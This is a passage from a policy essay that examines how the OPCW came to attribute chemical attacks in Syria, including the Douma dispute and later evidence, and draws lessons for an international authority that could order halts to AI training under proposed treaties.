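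The panel had already admitted some of these problems. It had stayed away from Khan Shaykhun because of the fighting, and someone had filled the crater with concrete. Unidentified people had recovered the bomb fragments, which reduced their value as evidence. Investigators visited the suspected air base at Sha'irat but took no samples because they saw little chance of finding traces of a single munition on a site of about ten square kilometres. They were probably right, but taking samples and finding nothing would have harmed the report less than taking none.

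Russia also accused the investigators of favouring the air strike explanation from the start. In the letter's French version, the Russian Federation (2017) attacked the argument that no witness had seen anyone place a device, asking who would do that in front of witnesses. This is a good point, but the panel had used the lack of witnesses only to support its physical evidence from the crater. Edmond Mulet, the head of the panel, told the Security Council on 7 November that the panel had considered eight scenarios, including a staged attack. He acknowledged that it could not establish with certainty the type of aircraft or where it had taken off, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017).

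The Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank, raised further doubts in *The End of OPCW-UN mechanism. What Stands Behind the Russian “No”?* It argued that someone could have altered the videos' metadata and that the flight maps did not show with high confidence that the jet could have bombed the town. Forensic analysts had found no sign of manipulation in the footage. The criticism of the maps is fairer, because only the American map put an aircraft above the town.

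The hospital records were harder to explain because they showed 57 patients arriving implausibly early, including ten at a hospital 125 kilometres away at seven in the morning. The panel did not investigate this and could not tell whether the cause was staging or poor record-keeping in the chaos. One patient's urine tested positive for a breakdown product of sarin while the blood tested negative. Medical experts considered that combination impossible, and the panel attributed it to contamination.

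These gaps are real, but the staging theory has larger ones. Whoever staged the attack would have needed a large amount of sarin made with the government's own ingredient and a way to imitate a falling bomb's impact. The panel did not settle every question, but its conclusion is much more likely than staging.

### The vetoes of late 2017

Russia vetoed an extension of the Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the panel released its Khan Shaykhun report. It vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate on 16 and 17 November, and the panel closed.

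These vetoes stopped the Security Council from adopting resolutions, but they didn't settle whether the panel's findings were sound. The first veto came before governments had seen the report. The Council never adopted or rejected the findings, and they remained on record.

The panel's mandate would expire unless the Council passed a new resolution, which Russia could block alone. A trigger authority for AI would face the same risk if its mandate needed regular renewal and any one government could block that renewal.

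Western governments in turn rejected Russian proposals for a different investigative body, including one with a mandate beyond Syria. The Fact-Finding Mission continued to confirm attacks, but no international body could attribute them. In June 2018 it reported that chlorine and sarin had very likely been used at Ltamenah in March 2017. Ahmet Üzümcü, the OPCW's Director-General, called the lack of attribution a "major gap" (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*).

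### The special session of June 2018

At the end of May 2018, Britain and ten other states requested a special session of the Conference of the States Parties. They were also responding to the nerve agent poisoning of a former Russian spy and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury that March, for which Britain blamed Russia.

According to Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018), member states had not requested such a session since 2002. That year the United States forced out the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani. Meier writes that Washington feared his inspectors' work would weaken its case for war in Iraq. The United States had therefore turned against the OPCW when its work became inconvenient, as Russia later did.

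Britain circulated a draft on 13 June and a substantially revised version, with 30 co-sponsors, on 22 June. When the session opened on 26 June, its opponents forced a vote on the agenda, which passed by 98 to 9. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi then each proposed an amendment to the British draft. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that none received more than 23 votes and that at least 76 states voted against each. Russia and China had submitted a rival draft but withdrew it in favour of one from Burundi.

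On 27 June the Conference adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, and Burundi withdrew its own draft. India and South Africa voted against the British draft. India had also voted against all five amendments, so it was not simply following Russia.

The OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) accepted the findings of the defunct Joint Investigative Mechanism. The Conference condemned the attacks that the Mechanism had attributed to Syria and concluded that Syria must have failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons. It instructed the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria where the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use of chemical weapons and the Mechanism had not issued a report. The secretariat would send its results to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General but did not need approval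 from either to make a finding.

The new power was more limited outside Syria, where the Director-General could help identify attackers if a state was investigating an attack on its own territory and asked for help.

### How the voting rule decided the result

Abstentions do not count towards the two-thirds majority that the Conference needs, and this decided the outcome, as a comparison with stricter rules shows.

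| Two-thirds of | Votes needed | Result with 82 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for and against (the actual rule) | 71 | Adopted |
| Votes for, against and abstaining | 88 | Rejected |
| The 152 states attending | 102 | Rejected |
| All 193 members | 129 | Rejected |

The 82 states that voted for the draft made up only about 42 per cent of the OPCW's membership. Opponents had 24 votes and needed 42 to block it, so the draft would have failed if 18 of the 26 abstaining states had voted against it.

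Governments might have behaved differently under another rule, so the comparison does not prove that the proposal would have failed in practice. But the actual rule let governments avoid taking sides by abstaining, without blocking the decision. At the Executive Council, the same abstentions would have had the same effect as votes against.

### Whether the Conference had the power

Russia based its legal argument on a premise its opponents shared, that the Conference has only the powers the Chemical Weapons Convention gives it. Kalamanov (2018), the head of Russia's delegation, claimed in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* that no OPCW organ has a mandate to attribute a violation. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* reports that Iran likewise argued that the Convention gave the Director-General and the secretariat no right to attribute violations.

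The Convention does not expressly mention naming attackers. The sponsors relied on the general powers in Article VIII, under which the Conference may consider any matter within the Convention's scope, must act to promote its purpose and must review compliance. Üzümcü had argued in May that "nothing in the Convention" ruled out naming attackers. The sponsors had the better argument about the Conference itself. The Convention forbids its parties to use chemical weapons, and governments cannot review a party's compliance with that ban without asking whether it carried out an attack.

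It is less clear that the Conference could give this judgement to the secretariat, and Russia's objection is strongest on this point. Under Article VIII the secretariat reports doubts about compliance, and the policy organs consider them. The British draft relied instead on the verification annex, which already lets inspectors report information that might identify a weapon's origin. Under the draft, the secretariat would identify perpetrators by reporting "all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons used. This stretches the annex, because a weapon's origin is not the same as its user, as the Khan Shaykhun investigators had pointed out about the sarin. Meier supports the decision but accepts that it moves the boundary between technical verification and political assessment.

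Russia concluded that the OPCW could gain the function only through an amendment under Article XV. A single vote against such an amendment defeats it, so either Syria or Russia could have blocked it. This explains why the sponsors avoided an amendment, but does not prove that they were entitled to. Kalamanov also objected that the decision created obligations that states had not accepted when they joined, but it mainly gave instructions to the secretariat. Members would have to help pay for the work, but the Convention already required Syria to declare its weapons and stop using them.

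Kalamanov also argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states and that attribution is an important part of that power. Vasily Nebenzya, the Russian ambassador who had signed the 2017 letter, said that only an agreement in the Council could legitimately restore an attribution body. But a body can name an attacker without coercing anyone. The Joint Investigative Mechanism's findings had brought no UN penalties on Syria, and the decision left enforcement with the Council. The IAEA Board had also found Iran in non-compliance before the Council acted, and Russia had voted to report Iran in 2006. Russia could answer that the IAEA Statute provides for such a finding, whereas the Convention doesn't mention attribution. Even so, the Council's creation of an attribution body in 2015 doesn't show that only the Council can attribute attacks.

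Russia's remaining objection was that the OPCW had no right to evaluate the Joint Investigative Mechanism's results, because the Mechanism was not created by the OPCW and did not report to it. The legal argument is weak, since governments may consider evidence from any source and the OPCW had supplied much of the evidence. The objection is stronger as a complaint about fairness, because a two-day diplomatic meeting was a poor place to re-examine a disputed crater.

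Syria gave eight reasons for voting against the decision, including a claim that its sponsors had used threats and intimidation.

### The counter-proposal and the budget

The secretariat now had a mandate but needed money for investigators. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted on a 2019 budget that included this money. The vote was 27 in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions, which left the budget one vote short of passing. A Russian alternative received 6 votes.

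The meeting also heard about an attempt to spy on the OPCW. The Dutch defence minister had disclosed that Russian military intelligence officers had prepared in April to hack the organisation's networks from near its headquarters. Dutch intelligence had stopped them and escorted them out of the country. The secretariat found no evidence that they had compromised any information.

When the dispute returned to the full Conference in November, Russia and China proposed that the Executive Council set up a working group, open to all members, to review how the June decision should be carried out. Investigations would have had to wait for the review. Attempts to amend the decision or vote it down had failed, and this was an attempt to weaken it by delaying it. The proposal lost by 82 votes to 30, with 31 abstentions.

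The Conference then rejected three Russian and Iranian amendments to the budget and passed it by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. That was about 79 per cent of the votes for and against. The budget had failed in the Council with a larger share, about 84 per cent, only because abstentions counted against it there.

Kalamanov said that Russia was not trying to "kill" the budget and wanted a version everyone could accept. The OPCW usually agrees its budgets by consensus, but requiring consensus on this one would have let Russia veto the investigators' funding. The five-yearly review conference that followed was the first to end without an agreed final document.

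The budget paid for a team of 10 to 12 investigators, who were to begin work in early 2019. Al-Bab's *Syria chemical attacks* cites Russian reports that put the cost at $2.4 million.

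## Syria from 2019 to 2026, the attribution reports and the dispute over Douma

In June 2019 the OPCW secretariat's new Investigation and Identification Team began identifying those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, as the Conference had instructed a year earlier. It chose cases from the attacks within its mandate based on their severity, the evidence available and the chemical involved.

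The team establishes facts but cannot find a state in non-compliance or convict anyone. Its coordinator left the next steps to the policy organs and the courts when presenting the report on Douma, according to OPCW (2023). However, the team's findings leave the policy organs less to decide than the IAEA Board has, because a government that accepts that Syria's air force dropped chlorine on a town can hardly deny that Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention.

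### How the team builds a case

Like the Joint Investigative Mechanism before it, the team cannot compel evidence. It starts with the Fact-Finding Mission's file and adds interviews, laboratory work, satellite images, flight data and videos it has checked for authenticity. The evidence for its third report, on Douma, included more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples (OPCW, 2023). The team also consulted ten outside experts. It anonymised accounts from 55 people before giving them to its toxicologist, to reduce bias.

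Like the Mechanism, the investigators then list the possible accounts of the incident. For Douma they considered four:

- Someone prepared chemical weapons elsewhere, brought them to the site and used them there.
- An aircraft dropped them.
- Someone launched or spread them in another way.
- No chemical attack took place, and someone planted chemicals afterwards to blame one side.

Syria and Russia supported the last account, claiming that armed groups and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue service, had staged the attack with Western help. The team asked what each account would have required and looked for the traces it should have left. For example, a hoax with household bleach should leave different chemicals, in different places, than a release of chlorine gas.

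The team reaches a conclusion only when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" it, meaning a sufficient and reliable body of information. Commissions of inquiry often use this standard. The International Criminal Court uses the same wording for arrest warrants, but it needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The OPCW's members have therefore penalised Syria on evidence that would justify an arrest warrant but not necessarily a conviction. This standard is defensible for a penalty like the loss of a vote, which governments can reverse. They could also reverse a halt to AI training, but a mistaken halt would do far more harm.

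### The five reports

The team has published five reports. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* counts seven attacks across them, because the first report covers three attacks on the same town within a week. The fifth report, OPCW (2026), gives the dates of the other four attacks.

| Place | Date of attack | Agent | Party named | Report | Time from attack to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah | 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | Syrian air force | 8 April 2020 | 3 years |
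| Saraqib | 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 12 April 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
| Douma | 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 27 January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
| Marea | 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State | 22 February 2024 | 8 years 5 months |
| Kafr Zeita | 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 21 January 2026 | 9 years 3 months |

The team is responsible for only part of this delay. It did not exist when the attacks took place, and it published its first report ten months after starting work. But it then spent about two years on Douma and almost as long on Kafr Zeita. A trigger authority for AI would have to reach its findings much faster, and before the harm occurs.

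The Ltamenah report fits the Mechanism's earlier findings. According to the text quoted in Al-Bab (2020), a Syrian Su-22 jet from Shayrat airbase dropped a sarin bomb on the town on 30 March 2017. The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun came five days later, and the Mechanism had looked at the same airbase when it investigated that attack. Al-Monitor's *Probe finds Syrian air force likely used chlorine in 2018 attack* (2021) reports that the team blamed the Saraqib attack on a helicopter controlled by the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit. The Marea attack came eleven days after another mustard attack there, which the Mechanism had already attributed to Islamic State.

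### The attack on Douma

By April 2018 Douma was the last opposition-held town in eastern Ghouta, which government forces had besieged for five years. Jaysh al-Islam, the armed group in control, was negotiating its surrender with Russian mediators. The talks broke down on 6 April, and heavy air strikes resumed.

On the evening of 7 April, residents reported a chemical attack on two apartment buildings. Rescuers and residents found a yellow gas cylinder on a rooftop balcony of one building, with its front end in a hole in the concrete. In the other building, a similar cylinder lay on a bed in a room with a large hole in the ceiling. The team later concluded that 43 people had died in the first building. The other building was empty at the time. The next morning, Jaysh al-Islam agreed to surrender.

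Syria and Russia argued that using chemical weapons would have been militarily and politically pointless. But people familiar with the negotiations told the team that the attack, together with the threat of more shelling, had played a key role in the surrender. Their account weakens the argument that the government had nothing to gain, though it does not prove who carried out the attack.

The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites on 14 April. Inspectors from the Fact-Finding Mission did not reach the buildings until 21 and 25 April, when Russian military police were in charge of security there. Photographs show that by then people had turned the roof cylinder around and removed most of its metal frame.

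In March 2019 the mission reported "reasonable grounds" that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine gas. It found no nerve agent, and said it was "possible" that the gas had come from the two cylinders. The mission had no mandate to name an attacker, but Al-Bab (2019) pointed out that the rebels had no aircraft. The government's side must therefore have dropped the cylinders if they had fallen from the sky, while the opposition was the obvious suspect if someone had carried them upstairs. The question of guilt came to depend on whether falling cylinders had made the two holes in the concrete.

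### The leaked assessment and the inquiry

In May 2019 a group of academics published an internal paper by Ian Henderson, an engineer on the OPCW's staff, that the mission had left out of its report. Henderson had compared the damage in Douma with computer simulations and saw a "higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed".

WikiLeaks published more internal documents later that year, including a June 2018 complaint by Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had worked on the mission. He objected that a redrafted interim report overstated the evidence for chlorine and left out doubts about the victims' symptoms.

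Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, said that Henderson's paper bore on attribution, which was outside the mission's mandate, and that Henderson had been asked to give it to the new team instead. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the mission had commissioned three outside experts to study the same craters and had used their conclusions. If their work was within the mandate, then so was Henderson's disagreement with it as an engineer.

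Arias also ordered an inquiry into the leaks and published its results in February 2020. The investigators concluded that Henderson and Whelan had breached their duty of confidentiality. Arias said that Henderson was never a member of the mission and played only a minor supporting role, and that Whelan left the OPCW before it did most of its analysis. He said they were "not whistle-blowers". Both men disputed this account of their work. The inquiry examined their conduct and roles, so its findings could not establish whether their technical objections were right.

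### How far did the cylinders fall?

The team answered Henderson in its Douma report, almost four years after he wrote his paper. The team's experts simulated nearly 80,000 cylinder falls, and outside institutions dropped replicas onto copies of the roof.

Henderson's best-known argument was that someone had placed the roof cylinder in a crater that was already there. He calculated that a cylinder dropped from a helicopter would have gone right through the concrete instead of stopping in the hole, but he assumed a fall of at least 500 metres.

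Without air resistance, an object that falls from a height *h* lands at a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. In the table below, the speeds for 16 and 500 metres come from this formula. The other two rows come from the team's simulations, which include air resistance.

| Height of fall | Speed at impact | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 m | About 18 m/s | Drop from a taller building beside the bedroom; too slow to break through the roof |
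| 140 to 250 m | 50 to 60 m/s | Matches the damage in both buildings |
| 500 m | About 99 m/s | Henderson's minimum height |
| 1,000 m | About 125 m/s | Fast enough to damage the bedroom floor as well, which did not happen |

The team's experts thought the roof cylinder had hit at about 55 metres per second, which means a fall of roughly 175 metres. A fall from 500 metres would have delivered nearly three times as much energy. On their reading, Henderson had ruled out a fall from 500 metres but not a fall from a lower height.

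Henderson's assumption had some basis, because a helicopter at 175 metres is an easy target for people on the ground. But according to the team he gave no reason for it, and the attack took place after sunset, when a low flight would have been less dangerous. In its answer, the team worked backwards from the damage to the height, so its simulations show only that a falling cylinder could have made the hole. The team also could not tell whether the cylinder had struck a wall first, in which case it would have fallen from higher up.

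Other evidence from the roof is harder to explain unless the cylinder fell. Square marks on the cylinder's side matched a metal mesh lying beside it, as if the cylinder had hit the mesh at speed. The steel bars in the concrete were bent towards the room below. The team found no sign that an explosion had made the hole.

### Could the bedroom cylinder have come through the ceiling?

Henderson also could not find a way for the cylinder on the bed to have passed through the hole in the roof with its valve intact, or explain how it had then moved sideways onto the bed.

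The hole was 166 centimetres long. The cylinder and its frame had originally measured about 167.5 centimetres, so Henderson was right that the intact object would not quite have fitted lying flat. But the impact had bent the fins and torn the end of the frame. The team's experts put the damaged object's length at about 150 centimetres, short enough to fit. This answers Henderson's objection well, although it depends on the frame having crumpled as the cylinder broke through the roof.

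The dissenters' strongest engineering argument concerns the bed, which was not under the hole. The cylinder also pointed in the opposite direction from the one in which the experts thought it had landed. The experts suggested that the cylinder lost most of its speed breaking through the concrete, then turned over, bounced off the floor and came to rest on the bed. The damage to the furniture fits this explanation. Debris had hit the top of a wardrobe but not its side, and parts of the frame had probably struck a shower unit.

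The team called this movement "plausible" and observed that any other resting place in the room would have been just as unlikely. That is fair, since a tumbling object has to stop somewhere, but it shows only that the bounce was possible. Someone could also have moved the cylinder before the first known witnesses arrived around midnight, and that would be little evidence of how it had entered the building.

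### Was it chlorine gas?

Whelan argued that the traces of chlorinated chemicals at the site were too small and too common to prove that anyone had released chlorine gas. Bleach, for example, can produce some of the same compounds. In response, the team looked at which compounds were present and where.

Chlorine adds atoms one at a time to phenols, a family of chemicals found in many materials. Bleach can add up to three, but adding a fourth takes chlorine gas at high concentration. Laboratories found the compound with four chlorine atoms in concrete from the room under the roof cylinder, and in a pillow cover and flakes of paint from the bedroom. The compound also occurs as an impurity in a pesticide, but the samples contained none of the pesticide's main ingredient. Concrete from the street contained only compounds with one or two chlorine atoms, and a control sample taken 20 metres away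 had no reportable amount.

The concrete from the room under the roof is weaker evidence than the pillow cover and the paint, which inspectors collected themselves. Someone else collected the concrete on 8 April 2018, and it did not reach an OPCW-approved laboratory until 24 July. The team says it could reconstruct who had held the sample in between.

The team also had evidence from wood, which a laboratory exposed to concentrated chlorine again to see how much could still react. One chlorinated compound rose a hundredfold in the pieces least exposed to the original gas but only fivefold in the most exposed, where that gas had already used up most of the reactive material. Wood near the floor had received more chlorine than wood two metres up, as expected of a gas heavier than air.

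Conifer wood from both buildings contained a combination of chemicals that, according to the team's chemist, no single agent except chlorine gas would produce. Scientists learned of this combination only through the Douma investigation, so a hoaxer is unlikely to have planned it. (The same fact means that outside research on it was scarce when the team relied on it.)

In a video from about an hour after the attack, the visible end of the roof cylinder looked white, but the next day it was yellow. The team interpreted the white layer as frost, which forms when liquefied gas escapes quickly and cools its container. An empty cylinder carried upstairs would not have frosted over.

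### Why did so many people die near the gas?

Whelan's most troubling objection concerned the victims' symptoms and where their bodies were found. According to minutes published by WikiLeaks, toxicologists who met the mission's staff in June 2018 said the symptoms in the videos did not match chlorine exposure. Chlorine has a strong smell and irritates the lungs, so people normally try to escape it. Yet many of the dead lay on the floors below the roof cylinder, some with foam around their mouths.

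The team consulted a different toxicologist and used two independent models of how the gas spread. The models suggested that the stairs, the only way out of the upper apartments, became impassable within 20 seconds on the third floor and 60 seconds on the second. All floors reached deadly levels within three minutes. The team estimated a gas concentration of at least 1,000 parts per million. Concentrations above 400 parts per million can kill within minutes.

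Witnesses also explained why people had moved towards the gas. Residents had taken shelter in the basement from conventional bombing, but some climbed because the advice in a chemical attack was to go up, since chlorine sinks. They did not know that the gas was coming from the roof.

This accounts for the position of the bodies better than for the disagreement among toxicologists. The team conceded that none of the symptoms was unique to chlorine. It also saw constricted pupils in the footage, which are better known as a sign of nerve agents, although no sample contained a nerve agent. Its evidence that nobody had brought the bodies from elsewhere is also limited. It saw no wounds on them, and their stiffness suggested that the people had died no more than 9 to 16 hours before rescuers carried them out, a range that could include several hours before the attack.

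### Staging and the last step to Syria

A hoax would have required people to carry two large cylinders up several flights of stairs during heavy shelling, without anyone recording it. The team gives a weight of 297 kilograms for each, but that assumes a cylinder full of chlorine, and an empty one would have been easier to carry. The hoaxers would then have needed another source of concentrated gas, and ways to cover the roof cylinder in frost and leave the right chemicals in the right places. The evidence as a whole makes a drop from the air much more likely than a hoax.

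Helicopter records support this conclusion. Observers recorded no helicopters over Douma between 17.40 and 19.04, then at least five between 19.10 and 19.38. Five had taken off from Dumayr airbase, about 32 kilometres away, between 19.00 and 19.23. Fourteen witnesses placed the attack between 19.10 and 19.40.

The evidence about who operated the helicopter is weaker. Syria and Russia both flew the same type, and Russian forces shared Dumayr with the Tiger Forces. The team attributed the helicopter to Syria because the Syrian air force had assigned seven of this type to the Tiger Forces and had dropped similar cylinders before. The team had no conclusive information that anyone else was flying them over Douma at the time. This evidence meets the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", but it would be a weak point in a criminal trial.

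Nobody can now re-examine the cylinders. In 2018 Syria told the OPCW that it was keeping them in a secure place for its own investigation. In July 2021 it reported that an air strike had destroyed them a month earlier. The team asked repeatedly for the results of Syria's investigation but never received them.

### What the handling of dissent cost the secretariat

The secretariat had good answers to most of Henderson's points but did not publish them until January 2023, more than three and a half years after his paper became public. Stars and Stripes (2023) describes the case as a magnet for Russian-backed disinformation, though the disagreement within the OPCW was real.

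The three expert reports the mission commissioned are still confidential, according to the OPCW report. The public could read the leaked dissent in full but not the studies it contradicted. WikiLeaks also published an email in which a senior official told staff to remove Henderson's paper, and any trace of it, from an internal archive. The instruction looked like a cover-up, though there may have been a procedural reason for it.

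Henderson put his case to members of the Security Council by video in January 2020, at an informal meeting that Russia organised. That October Russia tried to have José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, address the Council in support of the inspectors, but it lost the vote on whether to let him.

The secretariat did not visibly lose votes over the dispute. In April 2021, after the leaks, the Conference voted to penalise Syria by a larger margin than it had voted to let the secretariat name attackers in 2018. The dispute mainly damaged the secretariat's reputation among people who already had doubts, and its ability to answer Russia's charge that it was hiding something.

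The secretariat could have limited this damage by publishing Henderson's paper with a reply in March 2019. An AI safety institute asked to declare a danger will also employ people who disagree with its finding. If it keeps their objections out of the report, it should expect those objections to leak.

### Deadlines, votes and penalties

The Executive Council responded to the first report within three months. In July 2020 it gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, and to declare any chemical weapons it still had. In October Arias reported that Syria had done neither.

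On 21 April 2021, nine days after the Saraqib report, the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Executive Council and to hold office in the OPCW's policy organs. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. No member had lost these rights before. The penalty was mostly symbolic, since Syria's vote had rarely decided anything and Syria remained a member with the same obligations.

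Arias presented the Douma finding to the Security Council in February 2023, as UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* reports. The Council imposed no penalty, and Russia could have vetoed one. That November the Conference used its own power to recommend collective measures, calling on governments to stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and equipment that could help make weapons. The decision passed by 69 votes to 10, with 45 abstentions, so only about 36 per cent of the OPCW's members voted for it.

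Russia rejected the whole process. In January 2022 the secretariat asked Russia for evidence about Douma. Russia answered that the Conference had exceeded its powers in 2018 and that states therefore had no duty to cooperate with the team. It sent no evidence that the attack was staged, although such evidence would have helped Syria's defence.

### After the change of government

Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. His fall created a rare chance to check the attribution findings against the accused government's own records, since such a government usually stays in power and keeps its records closed. But the new authorities have their own reasons to blame Assad, because they came from the armed opposition, which he and Russia had accused of staging attacks.

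The team had begun its investigation of Kafr Zeita in March 2024, under the old government. The new government gave the team full access to the country and original documents about the incident. No Syrian government had cooperated with one of the team's investigations before. The team also had the cylinder, which the OPCW had stored since April 2017, so laboratories could test its paint, the corrosion inside it and the remains of its brass valve.

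The OPCW published the fifth report on 21 January 2026. The team concluded that a Syrian helicopter from Hama airbase, under the control of the Tiger Forces, had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near a hospital in a cave system. The gas injured 35 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more. The team considered the former government's explanations but found no concrete information to support them.

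In March 2026 the secretariat added a note to the report's table of cylinder markings, explaining that industrial gas cylinders are meant for multiple uses (OPCW, 2026). Markings alone are therefore weak evidence of who turned a cylinder into a weapon.

The European Union accepted the finding, declared "full confidence" in the team and said it was ready to consider further sanctions, according to The Brussels Times. Russia kept its position even after the government it had been defending was no longer in power. At a Security Council meeting covered in the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, its representative accused the OPCW of fabricating evidence and relying on "mock witnesses". China asked for solid evidence and proper procedures without openly rejecting the findings.

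At the same meeting, a UN official said that more than 100 places might have been involved in Syria's chemical programme, in addition to the 26 it had declared. Syria's representative said that OPCW teams had visited 23 sites in eight trips and had met no restrictions.

In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with materials, equipment and documents. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW said there were more than 70 munitions and the find included ingredients for sarin. The OPCW has confirmed the discovery, but Defence24 attributes the figure to the Syrian side. In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

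The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *OPCW reinstates Syria’s voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'*, 2026). The decision had 67 co-sponsors and passed by consensus. The Council acted before disarmament was complete. Of the 26 problems the secretariat had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014, 19 were still open when Defence24 reviewed the case after the August destruction. Members were rewarding cooperation, which gives future governments in Syria's position a reason to cooperate.

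In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 empty bombs designed to carry chemical agents. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) calls this the first such effort since 2014.

Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor, described this work to the Conference on 24 November. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), an article for Syria's state news agency, reports that she also said inspectors had found suspected production or weapons equipment earlier that month. The article mentions no new evidence about any particular attack.

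### Which earlier findings the new evidence confirms

The discoveries since 2024 support some of the OPCW's findings much more than others.

| Earlier finding | Who made it | What the new evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Syria's declaration was incomplete | Secretariat, from 2014 | Confirms it, through undeclared munitions and Syria's own amendments |
| Syria had not declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons | Conference, 2018 | Confirms it, for the same reason |
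| Someone used chlorine at Kafr Zeita | Secretariat, 2022 | Supports it with Syrian documents and new tests, and names the Syrian air force |
| Syria carried out the attacks at Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma | Secretariat, 2020 to 2023 | Shows a similar chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita, but does not directly address these cases |
| Syria used sarin at Khan Shaykhun | Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2017 | Shows that Syria had hidden munitions and, by its ambassador's account, sarin ingredients, but not who attacked the town |
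| Islamic State used sulphur mustard | Joint Investigative Mechanism and secretariat | Nothing |

The finding about the declaration is the most secure, because inspectors have now found weapons that Assad's government had not declared. The 2020 deadline and the penalties that followed therefore did not make that government disclose everything.

The Kafr Zeita attribution is more persuasive than the earlier ones, but it is not an independent check on them. The same team applied the same methods and standard of proof, and its new documents came from a government hostile to Assad. The case still makes the other chlorine findings more plausible, because it involves the same military unit and the same kind of helicopter and cylinder as Saraqib and Douma.

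The bombs and sarin ingredients have almost no bearing on Douma, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical and an attacker did not need a secret stockpile to use it. The most relevant new evidence comes from medics who had treated patients there and who told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that Assad's security services had coerced them into denying the attack. Their account fits the team's own reports of threats against medical staff and undermines the witnesses whom Syria and Russia had presented. It does not explain how a cylinder ended up on a bed or prove whose helicopter dropped it. Flight logs from Dumayr or testimony from the crews could show whose it was, if those records and people still exist. Syria has detained 18 people suspected of involvement in the chemical programme and is preparing a first court hearing.

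## AI proposals from 2023 to 2026 and who would order the halt

Most AI treaties proposed since 2023 would regulate models by training compute, the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. In their review of the proposals, Scholefield and colleagues explain that compute was chosen because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because authorities can detect and count the chips used for training.

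A fixed compute limit does not need a trigger authority, because the treaty forbids anything above the limit and inspectors only have to establish how many FLOP a developer used. Other proposals depend on a judgement of risk, which someone has to make. The table sorts five proposals based on their descriptions in the review.

| Proposal | When training would have to stop | Does it contain a trigger? |
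|---|---|---|
| Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, except in a multinational consortium | No, the number decides |
| Tolga Bilge | Above 10²³ FLOP, except in a joint laboratory; above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP everywhere | No, the number decides |
| Robert Trager and colleagues | When a firm has no licence to train above a compute threshold | No, the agency certifies states |
| Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Above an "unacceptable" level of risk, until adequate safeguards exist | Yes, someone must judge the risk |
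| PauseAI, a campaign group | When tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities | Yes, one model at a time |

Fixed compute limits go out of date because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty would have states review its compute threshold at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Lowering a limit because AI has become more dangerous is close to declaring a danger, so whoever is allowed to lower it has part of a trigger authority's power.

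### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, first proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in Time magazine in 2024. States would agree to halt all potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control, and the AI safety institutes would decide when AI had reached that point.

In the 2025 paper, Scholefield and colleagues changed the institutes' role to judging individual models. The institutes would test each model above a compute threshold during training, and if they determined that it posed an unacceptable risk, states "should ensure its development is paused". A finding against one company's model would therefore not oblige its competitors to stop, whereas the 2024 version would have stopped them all.

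The paper is also unclear about who would pause development. Its abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but the treaty provisions leave "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement, including pauses, to the states. On the second reading, an institute's finding would create a duty, but each government would have to make its own companies comply.

The treaty has no voting rule for the network, and it may not need one. The most sensitive tests require security clearance and deep access, so institutes may be able to run them only on models developed in their own countries. The other institutes would then have to accept the results. In practice, an American institute would judge American models and a Chinese body would judge Chinese ones. (China had no official institute when the paper came out, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together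 did similar work.) At the IAEA and the OPCW, by contrast, an international staff establishes the facts about every state.

The 2024 article presented the institutes as independent because they are public bodies and most AI developers are private. Being public makes them independent of the companies but not of the governments that fund them. The IAEA's Director General is also under political control, but he answers to 35 governments instead of one.

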